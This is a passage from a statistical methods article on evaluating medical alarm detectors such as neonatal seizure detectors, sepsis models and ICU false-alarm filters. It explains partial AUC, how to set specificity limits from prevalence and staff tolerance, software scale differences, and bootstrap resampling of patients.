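SepsisAI's specificity at the 0.5 threshold was 96.8% when counted by hour, but 80.1% for warnings when counted by patient. The per-patient figure is lower because a patient who stays for many hours has many chances to set off a false warning. Every patient in the study had at least eight hours of data, so if false warnings had occurred at random hours, at most 77% of patients without sepsis would have had none, and far fewer over a stay of several days. The actual figure was 80%, which suggests that the false warnings were concentrated in particular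 patients.

A 90% specificity limit is much stricter when each patient counts as one test than when each hour does. Scoring by patient allows at most one in ten patients without sepsis to ever get a false alarm, while scoring by hour allows these patients an average of 2.4 false warnings each per day. However, scoring by patient hides repeated false alarms, because a patient with one counts the same as a patient with twenty.

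The unit can also change the AUC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used 31,951 hospital stays to test a sepsis model built into a widely used hospital records system. When they scored each stay by its highest prediction before any sepsis began, the AUC was 0.86. When they scored every prediction separately, it was 0.62, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. Under the first method, the model gets credit for a stay if it is right once. The second also counts the times when a patient who later developed sepsis still looked well, which probably explains part of the drop.

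### Drawing the ROC curve after the processing

Staff hear only the alarms that remain after smoothing, collars and alert rules, so the ROC curve should describe the output at that stage. Otherwise, comparisons between detectors can be badly misleading. Processing raised the Cork detector's AUC from 86.5% to 96.3%, a bigger difference than researchers usually find between rival detectors.

*CMEpiNet* computes the AUC from raw window probabilities but computes event sensitivity and false alarms per hour from processed output, so a reader can't combine the two sets of figures to assess the detector as a whole. *CosFNet*, a paper on another seizure detector, keeps the processing settings fixed and varies only the threshold, which is the better method. For each threshold, the evaluator runs the complete software, compares the windows flagged after processing with the specialists' marks, and plots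 the resulting sensitivity and false positive rate as one point.

For many rules there is a shortcut, which is to turn the rule into a new score:

- With a collar, a window's new score is the highest smoothed score among the windows within reach of the collar.
- With a rule of three warnings in five hours, the new score is the third-highest of the last five hourly scores.
- For a whole patient, it is the highest value that this new score reaches during the stay.

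In each case the new score passes the threshold exactly when the software would raise the alarm, so an ordinary ROC curve of the new scores is correct.

The processing settings should be fixed before the final test. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* describes choosing them on separate validation data, which avoids the slight optimistic bias in the 2011 result.

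### Pooling recordings or averaging patients

An evaluator can pool all patients' windows and draw one ROC curve, or compute an AUC for each patient and take the average. Pooling gives more weight to patients with long recordings or many seizures. In the Cork study, one baby spent nearly 14 of 24 hours in seizure and accounted for about 30% of all seizure time. Another had six seizures totalling about six minutes, or 0.2% of all seizure time. When Temko and colleagues averaged the AUCs over patients, each of the 17 babies had equal weight.

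Averaging across patients can give a few events a large influence on the result. One baby had only three seizures, so missing one of them lowered the average share of seizures detected by two percentage points. A high AUC for a single patient can also be misleading. Another baby had six seizures and an AUC of 98%, but the detector found only three of the six at 0.5 false alarms per hour.

More seriously, averaging ignores whether one threshold suits everyone. Suppose a detector gives one baby scores of 0.1 to 0.3 in quiet periods and 0.4 to 0.5 in seizures. A second baby, whose EEG is noisier, scores 0.6 to 0.7 in quiet periods and 0.8 to 0.9 in seizures. Each baby has a perfect AUC of 1, so the average is also 1. But a threshold low enough to catch the first baby's seizures would sound the alarm continuously for the second. Pooling the windows reveals this problem by lowering the AUC to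 0.75, if both babies contribute the same number of seizure windows and the same number of quiet windows.

A partial AUC averaged over patients has the same weakness, since a 10% false positive rate can correspond to a different threshold for each patient. If the ward will use one threshold for everyone, the pooled curve is closer to how the alarm will perform. Software can also correct for differences between patients. The detectors that Daly and colleagues compared adjust each baby's score according to that score's average over the previous ten minutes.

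A patient without events has no AUC, because there are no event windows to compare with the others. An average of per-patient AUCs therefore leaves out these patients and all their false alarms, whereas a pooled curve can include them.

Daly and colleagues tested their detectors on 78 newborns, 23 of whom had seizures. They describe the AUC in terms of about 16.5 million datapoints from the whole group, but datapoints from one baby are not independent, so estimating the uncertainty requires resampling patients. Their event results are averages over the 23 babies with seizures, so the paper's AUC90 and false alarms per hour describe different groups.

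The difference between such groups can be large. Temko and colleagues report 0.5 false alarms per hour for their 17 babies with seizures but only 0.12 for 47 healthy babies tested with the same detector. Averaging all 64 would have given 0.22, less than half the rate for the babies with seizures, although the detector was the same. They recommend reporting the two groups separately. Ward staff would also want figures for babies who are ill but have no seizures, since they will monitor many such babies.

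Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran a competition that tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients, mostly adults, who each had at least one seizure. They calculated event scores for each patient, then averaged them across patients. When an algorithm detected nothing in a patient, its precision was undefined, so they set it to zero. The winner had the highest average F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision), at 32%. A different algorithm had the best average rank across patients, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors under difficult conditions, uses the same scoring software but pools the counts instead of averaging by patient, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with the competition's.

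### Detection delay

A window-based ROC curve also ignores when in a seizure the alarm sounds. If one detector flags the first five minutes of a ten-minute seizure and another flags the last five, both have flagged half the seizure windows and can have the same AUC90, but only the first gives staff time to act. *RobustSeiz* notes that doctors treat a convulsive seizure that has lasted five minutes as an emergency, and that late treatment worsens the outcome. Event scoring has the same problem, since an alarm in the final seconds of a seizure still counts as a detection.

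Much of the delay comes from the processing that reduces false alarms. The Cork filter uses the seven windows after the current one, so it has to wait 28 seconds. Borowski and colleagues found that their filters responded to a sudden change after about half the length of the shortest stretch of data they used. Longer stretches removed more false alarms but also lost more true ones. In SepsisAI, waiting for three warnings reduced the median advance notice by two hours. An evaluator who chooses the processing by AUC90 alone will see the benefit of a longer filter but not the added delay.

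Collars make the curve look better than the alarm would perform at the bedside. When the software extends a detection backwards by 40 seconds, it flags windows that have already passed, and the analysis counts them as true positives even though no alarm sounded during them. Daly and colleagues use a 30-second collar and acknowledge that it delays detection by 30 seconds in real time, which they consider acceptable. An evaluator can avoid the false credit by counting a window as flagged only if the alarm would already have been sounding when the window ended.

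The simplest safeguard is to report the delay separately. *RobustSeiz* measures it from the marked start of each detected seizure to the start of the earliest matching alarm, and reports the median and the number of seizures detected. Early alarms have negative delays. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* sets those to zero, so an early alarm can't offset a late one in the average. Either way, missed seizures have no delay, so a detector that finds only the most obvious seizures may appear fast. Another method, which Shah and colleagues cite from earlier work, avoids this by counting a detection as correct only if it comes within two minutes of the seizure's start.

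## Choosing the range of specificity

AUC90 covers false positive rates up to 10%, a round number that is much too high for rare events. An evaluator can instead calculate a limit from how rare the event is, what share of events the detector should catch, and how many false alarms staff will accept.

### Precision at a given specificity

Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Out of all tests, a share s·p are true positives and a share f·(1 − p) are false positives, so

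precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 tests at a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 98% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 99% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

All four rows fall within the range that AUC90 covers, but the share of alarms that are true varies across them from nearly nine in ten to fewer than one in ten.

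### How many false alarms clinicians accept

The most specific answer comes from a South Korean survey of critical care physicians, *Current status of the rapid response system and early warning score* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022). It asked how many false positives per true positive would be acceptable from the scores that hospitals use to call a rapid response team to a deteriorating patient. The median answer was 2.5, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.0.

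A ratio of 2.5 false alarms to one true alarm is a precision of 1/3.5, or 28.6%. The middle half of the answers corresponds to precisions between 25% and 40%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting precision as the "number needed to evaluate", which here is 3.5 patients seen for each deterioration found.

The physicians cared more about false alarms than about missed deteriorations. When asked for the main shortcoming of current scores, 44% chose unnecessary work caused by false positives and 18% chose missed deteriorations. But only 116 of 407 physicians completed the survey, and fewer than half of those used an early warning score at work, so many of the answers were hypothetical.

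Nurses' views are harder to turn into a number. In focus groups described in *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, surgical ward nurses said they would want alarms only if the alarms were fully reliable. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, lists frequent false positives and low perceived precision among the reasons some professionals distrust sepsis alerts.

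People may also act differently from how they say they would. The nurses on Bonafide's ward generally kept coming to the bedside even though almost none of the alarms needed action. A hospital would do better to ask its own staff what they will tolerate, but the Korean figure is a reasonable starting point until it does.

### From tolerance to a limit

Solving the precision formula for f gives the highest false positive rate compatible with a minimum precision a:

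f ≤ s·p·(1 − a) / ((1 − p)·a)

The factor (1 − a)/a is the number of false alarms per true alarm, so with the Korean median the limit is 2.5·s·p/(1 − p). The table gives this limit at 80% sensitivity. The second row uses the prevalence in Daly's newborn recordings, and the last row uses the prevalence in Temko's. The 4.6% in the third row comes from a large study of hospital patients discussed below.

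| Prevalence | 1.5 false per true | 2.5 false per true | 3 false per true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 4.6% | 5.8% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| 17% | 25% | 41% | 49% |

The usual 10% limit on the false positive rate happens to be about right when prevalence is 4.6%, but when prevalence is 1%, four-fifths of the range below that limit is unusable.

At the prevalence in the last row, even a detector that flagged 41% of quiet EEG would meet the physicians' tolerance. An evaluator therefore has to use the prevalence expected on the ward where the detector will run, rather than the prevalence in the test data.

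The unit counted also matters. The physicians were thinking of calls to a patient, each of which takes someone's time. If the tests are eight-second windows instead, the same ratio compares minutes of false alarm with minutes of true alarm. One long seizure could then offset many short false alarms, which is probably not what the physicians meant.

The formula assumes a fixed sensitivity, but a detector's sensitivity changes with its threshold. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws the minimum precision as a straight line on the ROC graph, starting at the bottom left corner with a slope of a(1 − p)/((1 − a)p). Only points on or above the line meet the minimum precision.

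For the baby in the first section, with 50 quiet windows for every seizure window, a tolerance of 2.5 gives a line with a slope of 20. Detector A's curve crosses this line at a false positive rate of 3.6%, where its sensitivity is 71%. About three-quarters of its partial area up to a 10% false positive rate comes from thresholds beyond that point, where it produces more than 2.5 false windows for each true one.

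### How many alarms staff can answer

Precision says nothing about the total number of alarms. A detector could have excellent precision and still call staff more often than they can respond, so Ratigan and colleagues add a limit on capacity. With P events and N non-events in a shift, the number of alarms is P·s + N·f. If staff can answer at most K alarms, then

f ≤ (K − P·s) / N

Suppose software scores 500 patients once per shift and five of them (1%) are deteriorating. At 80% sensitivity, the software finds four of the five. If the response team can answer 12 alarms per shift, eight can be false, so the false positive rate among the other 495 patients can be at most 8/495, or 1.6%. The tolerance of 2.5 false alarms per true one would allow ten false alarms, so the team's capacity sets the limit. If the team could answer 14 or more alarms, the tolerance would set it.

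The two limits move in opposite directions as prevalence rises. If 23 of the 500 patients (4.6%) are deteriorating, the limit based on precision rises to 9.6%, but true alarms alone exceed the team's capacity. Even a perfect detector could call the team to only 12 of the 23, a sensitivity of 52%. No choice of specificity can fix this, so the hospital needs a larger team or a narrower definition of deterioration.

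For a detector that runs continuously, K should count alarm events, because those are what staff answer. Temko's detector produced one false alarm an hour at 90% specificity, or 12 per baby in a 12-hour shift. A nurse looking after two babies would get 24 per shift, so if the nurse could manage only four, the rate would have to fall to one-sixth. The corresponding false positive rate depends on how the false positive windows cluster, so the evaluator has to read it from the detector's results on test recordings.

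It is sensible to leave some margin with either limit. Ratigan and colleagues chose models that met a minimum precision of 50% on one set of intensive care patients, but some fell short on new patients from the same database. In one example, precision was 44%. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting the limits slightly stricter than necessary.

### Deriving the range from minimum performance or cost

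Some researchers have looked for criteria that do not depend on asking staff. Morasca and Lavazza (2020), in *On the assessment of software defect prediction models via ROC curves*, study how to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, but their method applies to any detector. Their baseline is someone who knows only the prevalence and flags that share of tests at random, which gives a sensitivity, false positive rate and precision all equal to the prevalence. A useful detector should do better on all three, so its false positive rate must be below the prevalence.

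For rare events this is strict. At 80% sensitivity it guarantees a precision of about 45%, well above what the Korean physicians asked for.

Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Considerations on the region of interest in the ROC space*, generalised the idea to let an evaluator set a minimum on any performance measure. One of their examples is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the detector's decisions agree with the truth on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

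They also show how to find the region where the harm from errors is acceptable, if one knows how much harm each kind of error does. The simplest version compares using the detector with having none. If a missed event does as much harm as C false alarms, the detector does more good than harm when f·(1 − p) is less than C·s·p. This is the earlier formula with C in place of the tolerated ratio.

Ratigan and colleagues cite economic estimates that a missed deterioration costs roughly 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. The next table compares the limits from all these criteria at 1% prevalence and 80% sensitivity.

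| Criterion | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Below the prevalence | 1.0% |
| At most 12 alarms per shift for 500 patients | 1.6% |
| At most 2.5 false alarms per true one | 2.0% |
| Matthews correlation of at least 0.35 | 4.1% |
| A miss costs 20 false alarms | 16% |
| A miss costs 40 false alarms | 32% |

The limits differ by a factor of 32, so the choice of criterion matters far more than precise arithmetic. The cost limits are the loosest partly because they mark the point where a detector stops being worth having, and the best threshold will usually be well below that point. They also assume that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, independent of the others. If false alarms make staff slower to answer the next true one, they do more harm than this and the limit should be lower.

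For an alarm that interrupts people, the limits based on staff tolerance and capacity have the clearest justification, because they concern the problem that high specificity is meant to solve. The comparison with guessing and the Matthews coefficient are more useful as checks when nobody has asked staff what they can tolerate or handle.

### Filters that silence alarms

The detectors discussed so far raise new alarms. Other software checks an existing monitor's alarms and silences those it classifies as false. For this software, silencing a true alarm is the worse mistake, so the evaluator has to restrict the partial AUC to a different part of the curve.

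The difference comes from what staff would have without the software. A new seizure detector that misses a seizure leaves them no worse off than before the hospital installed it, provided they haven't come to rely on it, but a filter that silences a true alarm takes away a warning they would have had.

The best-known test of such filters is a 2015 competition run by PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, with the conference Computing in Cardiology. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes how 38 teams tried to separate true from false alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from intensive care patients in four hospitals and had at least two experts review the signals for each alarm. They published 750 alarms for training and kept 500 for the test, of which 157 were true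 and 343 false.

In the real-time event, each program received the five minutes of signals before the alarm and had to decide whether to let it sound. The scoring rule was

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

A true positive (TP) is a true alarm that the program lets through, and a true negative (TN) is a false alarm that it silences. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm that it lets through, and a false negative (FN) is a true alarm that it silences. The rule counts each false negative five times.

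The table shows three teams' results, along with the scores that two trivial programs would get on the same test set.

| Program | True alarms kept | False alarms silenced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger's team (winner) | 92% | 88% | 81.4 |
| Couto's team | 89% | 91% | 79.0 |
| Fallet's team | 94% | 77% | 76.1 |
| Silence nothing | 100% | 0% | 31.4 |
| Silence everything | 0% | 100% | 30.4 |

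A program that silenced every alarm, including all 157 real emergencies, would have scored only one point less than one that silenced none. The factor of five is less severe than it sounds because there were more than twice as many false alarms as true ones, and the rule lets a program make up for errors of one kind by avoiding the other. At a score of around 80, silencing one more true alarm does not lower a program's score if it also silences about four more false ones.

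This affected the ranking. Couto's program silenced about 17 true alarms and Fallet's about nine, but Couto's ranked higher because it silenced nearly 50 more false alarms. A hospital that considers a silenced cardiac arrest unacceptable would choose differently.

Li, Johnson and Mark (2017) take that stricter view in *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit*, writing that the share of true alarms silenced "should arguably be exactly 0%" in clinical use. Their own program, which builds on the winner's method, does not meet this standard. It kept 90.8% of true alarms in the public data and silenced 83.8% of false ones.

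A limit of zero may be too strict. Staff already miss some true alarms among the many false ones, so they could answer more true alarms even with a filter that silenced 1% of them. Whether they would depends on how much faster or more reliably they respond once most false alarms are gone, and the ward studies have not established this.

Waiting longer makes the choice easier. In a second event, which used half of the test recordings, programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm. Fallet's program then silenced only 1% of true alarms and 80% of false ones. Half a minute is a long time for a patient whose heart has stopped, and Clifford and colleagues call it debatable whether such a delay would be acceptable in practice. They suggest reconsidering the standard for how quickly monitors must sound.

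### Which end of the curve to measure

For a filter, the useful part of the ROC curve is a thin strip along the top, where the filter keeps nearly all true alarms. An evaluator can measure only the area above a minimum sensitivity, such as 99%.

When true alarms are the positive class, AUC90 would measure the wrong part of the curve, because it covers programs that silence more than 90% of false alarms, however many true alarms they also silence. Among the nine leading real-time entries, only Couto's silenced that many false alarms, and it also silenced 11% of true alarms. If false alarms are the positive class, sensitivity and specificity swap, and high specificity becomes the right restriction. A paper on a filter therefore has to state which class is positive for readers to interpret a partial area.

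The full AUC cannot replace the partial AUC. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a neural network on 498 of the public PhysioNet alarms and reached an AUC of 0.822. At the default threshold, the network silenced 65 of the 158 true alarms, which would score about 50 under the competition's rule. A different threshold would keep more true alarms, but the AUC doesn't show how many false alarms the network would still silence there.

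A safer approach is to build the limit into the software. In *Reducing pulse oximetry false alarms without missing life-threatening events*, Nguyen, Jang and colleagues used MacMurchy and colleagues' recordings of 100 children. They trained a classifier to label each alarm true, false or uncertain while keeping the share of missed true alarms below a set maximum. The software lets uncertain alarms sound. It silenced 23% of false low-oxygen alarms and none of the alarms that needed action.

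That is a much smaller reduction than the competition entries achieved, yet the evidence that it is safe is still limited. The original recordings contained only 50 alarms of any kind that needed action. If a filter silences none of 50 true alarms, its real rate of silencing them could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to keep all of about 300 true alarms. The PhysioNet test set, with 157 true alarms, is too small to show this for any program.

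### Limits on both axes

An alarm detector also needs a minimum sensitivity, because one that almost never alarms is useless however precise it is. The ordinary partial AUC has no such minimum, so a detector that is too insensitive to use can score higher than a usable one.

Suppose a hospital wants at least 70% sensitivity at a false positive rate of at most 10%. Detector C catches 65% of events with almost no false positives but only 68% at the 10% limit. Detector D catches 50% at a false positive rate of 2% and 80% at 10%. Detector C has the larger partial area, about 0.067 compared with 0.057, but only Detector D can meet the hospital's requirement.

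Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, proposed a measure with both limits. The two-way partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve that lies to the left of the highest acceptable false positive rate and above the lowest acceptable sensitivity. With limits of 10% and 70%, this area lies inside a box measuring 0.1 × 0.3, so the highest possible score is 0.03. Detector C's curve never enters the box, so it scores zero. Detector D scores low, at 0.0013, because its curve enters only near the right-hand edge.

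One can compute the measure by comparing pairs, as Hanley and McNeil did for the full AUC. Here a pair adds to the total only if three conditions hold:

- The event scores higher than the non-event.
- The event's score is no higher than the threshold that gives the minimum sensitivity.
- The non-event's score is no lower than the threshold that gives the maximum false positive rate.

The two-way partial AUC is the number of such pairs divided by the number of all possible pairs. In effect, it measures how well the detector can tell the hardest events from the most misleading non-events.

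Before this, researchers who wanted a minimum sensitivity often started the area at the false positive rate where each curve reached it. Yang and colleagues show that this can pick the wrong curve, because it still counts the area below the minimum and uses a wider range for a curve that reaches the minimum at a lower false positive rate. Starting every curve at the same false positive rate instead gives each detector a different minimum sensitivity. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) questions why the minimum should differ between detectors with the same clinical use.

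Setting both limits also solves a problem with the precision formula, which depends on an assumed sensitivity. A limit of 2.0% at 1% prevalence assumes 80% sensitivity. A detector that catches only 40% of events at that limit produces five false alarms for each true one, twice as many as the physicians would tolerate. But if the evaluator calculates the limit from the minimum sensitivity, every point in the box has at least the required precision.

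The main weakness of the two-way measure is that the box can be very small. In the first section's example, a tolerance of 2.5 and a minimum sensitivity of 80% allow a false positive rate of 4%. At that rate Detector A has a sensitivity of 75% and Detector B 65%, so both score zero. The scores correctly show that neither detector is good enough, but not which is closer. The measure also depends on few cases. Of 200 seizure windows, only the 40 lowest-scoring count, and these could all come from one or two seizures.

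Making the box larger avoids this but can make the result meaningless. As an illustration, *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* compares two classifiers on sepsis data with minimum sensitivity and specificity both set at 40%. A specificity of 40% means flagging 60% of the patients without the event. Outside bodies set the limits for some diagnostic tests. The World Health Organization, for example, requires rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 to have a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 97%, but the Joint Commission sets no such figures for bedside alarms.

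### When a different limit changes the ranking

If one detector's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, it wins whatever the limit. If the curves cross, the winner can depend on it.

Ratigan and colleagues show this with NEWS, its successor NEWS2, and the Rothman Index, three scores that hospitals use to detect deterioration. They reanalysed ROC curves that Edelson and colleagues had published from 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in Connecticut. Within 24 hours, 4.6% of cases ended in death or transfer to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues had concluded that NEWS performed better than the other two.

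The curves cross, so Ratigan and colleagues ranked the scores under many combinations of minimum precision and staff capacity, using a measure that accounts for both. NEWS ranked first when staff could respond to more than 5% of all cases. With less capacity, NEWS2 was best if the hospital required high precision, and the Rothman Index was best if it accepted lower precision. Two hospitals with the same patients could reasonably choose different scores because one has a larger response team.

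The ranking by partial area can stay the same after the curves cross. Detector B's curve rises above Detector A's at a false positive rate of 10%, but Detector A has the larger partial area at every limit below 100%, because the area still includes its advantage at lower rates. Extending the limit past a crossing can therefore hide that the other detector is better at the added settings.

An evaluator who sees the curves first can also pick the limit that favours a preferred detector. The best protection is to fix the limit before comparing detectors, state the prevalence and tolerance it is based on, and report the partial area at a few stricter and looser limits. For a ward with 1% prevalence and the Korean physicians' range of answers, limits of 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.4% would be sensible.

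## Computing the partial area and its uncertainty

Once an evaluator has chosen the limit, the partial area can be computed with a few sums, but interpreting it takes more care because researchers and software report it on three different scales. The result is also less certain than the size of the test data suggests, because of the event-free windows, only the highest-scoring ones affect it, and most of those may come from a few patients.

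### From the curve to the area

Let ROC(t) be the detector's sensitivity at a false positive rate of t. The partial area up to a limit e is then

A = ∫₀ᵉ ROC(t) dt

With e = 1, this is the full AUC. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, suggested computing the area by numerical integration and tried the method on ratings of head CT scans. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, credit the idea to McClish and to Thompson and Zucchini (1989).

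Like the full AUC, the partial area can be read as a probability about pairs. Dodd and Pepe show that A is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event and that the non-event is among the highest-scoring share e of all non-events. The baby in the first section's example has 200 seizure windows and 10,000 quiet ones, so a limit of 10% keeps the 1,000 quiet windows with the highest scores. These form 200,000 of the 2 million possible pairs with the seizure windows, which is why a perfect detector gets 0.1. The other 9,000 quiet windows have no effect on the result, however low they score.

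A quick way to count the pairs is to find the share of seizure windows that outscore each quiet window inside the limit, add these shares, and divide by the total number of quiet windows. In a test with 10 seizure windows and 20 quiet ones, a 10% limit keeps two quiet windows. If four seizure windows outscore the highest-scoring quiet window and seven outscore the next, the partial area is (0.4 + 0.7)/20, or 0.055.

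An evaluator who has only a list of points on the curve can compute the partial area with the trapezoid rule. The evaluator multiplies the horizontal distance between each pair of neighbouring points by the average of their sensitivities, then adds up the results as far as the limit. If the limit falls between two points, the evaluator reads the sensitivity there off the straight line that joins them. The trapezoid rule and pair counting give the same answer when there are no tied scores.

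How the limit is handled matters when there are few non-events. Zhou, in *A Novel Alternative Estimator of pAUC Turns Out to Be the Same*, uses an example with 50 events and 50 non-events. A limit of 30% keeps 15 non-events and gives an area of 0.1492, and a limit of 32% keeps 16 and gives 0.1648. At 31%, plain pair counting still gives 0.1492, while linear interpolation between the two gives 0.157. Zhou also found that one option in the R package tpAUC returns the 32% value, 0.1648, for a limit of 30%. This is about 10% too high, and Zhou attributes it to a bug.

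Some researchers fit a smooth curve to the data and integrate that instead. McClish's method does this, assuming that the scores of events and non-events each follow a bell curve. Over a narrow range of false positive rates, such assumptions can cause large errors. Dodd and Pepe simulated a test in which 30% of events scored far above almost everything else and the other 70% had the same score distribution as non-events. Up to a false positive rate of 5%, one curve-fitting method overstated the area by 46% and another understated it by 81%. Over the full curve, the same methods were wrong by at most 9%. Pair counting was within about 1% of the true area in every range. A detector that finds obvious seizures and misses subtle ones could easily have a curve like this, so pair counting is the safer choice.

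### Two detectors whose curves cross

Detectors X and Y have these sensitivities at three false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% |

Both curves start at the bottom left corner, so three trapezoids make up the area under each curve up to a false positive rate of 10%. For Detector X they add up to 0.002 + 0.022 + 0.0375 = 0.0615, and for Detector Y to 0.001 + 0.019 + 0.04125 = 0.06125. The two areas differ by less than half a percent, yet Detector X finds twice as many events at 99% specificity. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 4.2%, and Detector Y's lead above that point almost exactly cancels Detector X's lead below it.

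With a limit of 5%, Detector X has the larger partial area, 0.024 compared with 0.020. With a limit of 11%, Detector Y would have the larger area if its ten-point lead continued a little beyond 10%.

When two detectors are this close, drawing straight lines between points can also change which one has the larger area. Between 0 and 1%, the straight line gives Detector X an area of 0.002. If the real curve rose to 40% almost immediately and then stayed flat, the area there would be about 0.004. That possible error of 0.002 is eight times the gap between the two detectors, so an evaluator should compute the area from all the scores rather than from a few published points.

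### One curve, three values

The raw area A can't exceed e, so its values look small. Dividing A by e gives the average sensitivity over false positive rates from 0 to e. This average is also the probability that a random event scores higher than a random non-event drawn from the highest-scoring fraction e of non-events.

McClish proposed a different rescaling:

½ [1 + (A − e²/2) / (e − e²/2)]

Here e²/2 is the partial area for random guessing and e is the partial area for a perfect detector. The formula turns the first into 0.5 and the second into 1, as on the full AUC's scale. For a limit of 10%, the three scales give:

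| Scale | Guessing | Perfect | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw area | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0615 | 0.06125 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.05 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.6125 |
| McClish's rescaling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.797 | 0.796 |

Detector X therefore scores 0.0615, 0.615 or 0.797 for the same curve and limit, depending on the scale. The choice of scale never changes which detector ranks first, but it makes published values easy to misread. If a paper reports an AUC90 of 79% and says only that a perfect detector would score 100%, the average sensitivity could be 79%, or 60% if the researchers used McClish's rescaling.

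A rescaled value M at limit e corresponds to an average sensitivity of (2 − e)·M − (1 − e), which is 1.9·M − 0.9 for a limit of 10%. Rescaling therefore roughly halves the differences between detectors. At a limit of 5%, Detectors X and Y have average sensitivities of 48% and 40%, eight points apart, but their rescaled values are 0.733 and 0.692.

MedCalc's *Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, a guide from the makers of a statistics program, recommends the rescaled value because readers can judge it by the usual standards for a full AUC. In its example, a test has a partial area of 0.148 up to a false positive rate of 20%. The rescaled value is 0.856, which the guide calls excellent. But the test's average sensitivity in that range is 74%, so on average it misses about a quarter of events, and whether that is good enough depends on the type of event.

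Rescaling also doesn't make values computed at different limits comparable. Detector X scores 0.797 at a limit of 10% and 0.733 at 5%, although the detector is the same. Average sensitivity has the same drawback but is easier to explain to clinicians, so it is the best of the three to report, always together with the limit.

### What common software returns

Software defaults may give an evaluator any of these scales except average sensitivity. The widely used R package pROC, documented in *Display and Analyze ROC Curves* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025), returns the raw area unless the user asks for McClish's rescaling. In Python, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* returns only the rescaled value once the user sets a limit. MedCalc reports both the raw and rescaled values.

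| Software | Setting for a 10% limit | Result for Detector X |
|---|---|---|
| pROC | partial.auc = c(1, 0.9) | 0.0615 |
| pROC, rescaled | the same, with partial.auc.correct = TRUE | 0.797 |
| scikit-learn | max_fpr = 0.1 | 0.797 |
| MedCalc | specificity from 90% to 100% | 0.0615 and 0.797 |

Two research groups could therefore run the same detector on the same recordings, one in R and one in Python, and publish partial AUCs of 0.06 and 0.80. pROC can also report percentages, which would make the first value 6.15%.

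If a user has already computed the full AUC in pROC and then requests a confidence interval for the partial area, the package by default ignores the new limit and returns the interval for the full AUC without a warning. The manual's remedy is to compute the partial area first and request the interval for that result.

### How little data lies within the limit

The partial area can be uncertain even when the test set has millions of windows. Of the example baby's 10,000 quiet windows, only the 1,000 highest-scoring affect the partial area at a limit of 10%, and only 100 at a limit of 1%. These windows are not independent, because false positives cluster. If false alarms last 2.7 minutes on average, as in Temko's study, 1,000 eight-second windows make up about 50 false alarms, and 100 windows make up about five, which could all come from one loose electrode.

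The seizure windows have the same problem. If the baby's 200 seizure windows were independent, they would contribute a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points to an average sensitivity of 61.5%. But they cover only 27 minutes, or about seven seizures of average length. If the detector caught or missed each seizure as a whole, the standard error would be about 18 points.

Pooling many babies helps, but a few can still dominate the result. Suppose 50 babies contribute equal amounts of quiet EEG, and one recording is so noisy that all its windows score high. That baby supplies 2% of all quiet windows but a fifth of those within a 10% limit. At a 1% limit, the baby has twice as many windows as the limit allows, so they could fill the whole range, and the partial area would compare the seizures only with that baby's noise.

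Even with independent cases, a narrower range makes the estimate less precise. In Dodd and Pepe's simulations with 50 events and 50 non-events, the standard error as a share of the area was about 50% larger with a 10% limit than with a 20% limit. At the 10% limit, the estimate was also about 4% too high on average, but this bias fell to 1.5% with 100 events and 100 non-events.

### Resampling patients

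The usual way to measure the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data. Dodd and Pepe recommend it for the partial area and draw whole subjects, not single measurements. For an alarm detector this means:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
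2. Include every window from each patient drawn, and include the windows twice if the patient appears twice.
3. Find the threshold that gives the chosen false positive rate in this new sample, and compute the partial area.
4. Repeat this at least 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

It is best to draw patients with and without events separately, so that every sample has a similar mix. Otherwise, if few patients had events, some samples may include no patients with events, and the partial area would be undefined for those samples.

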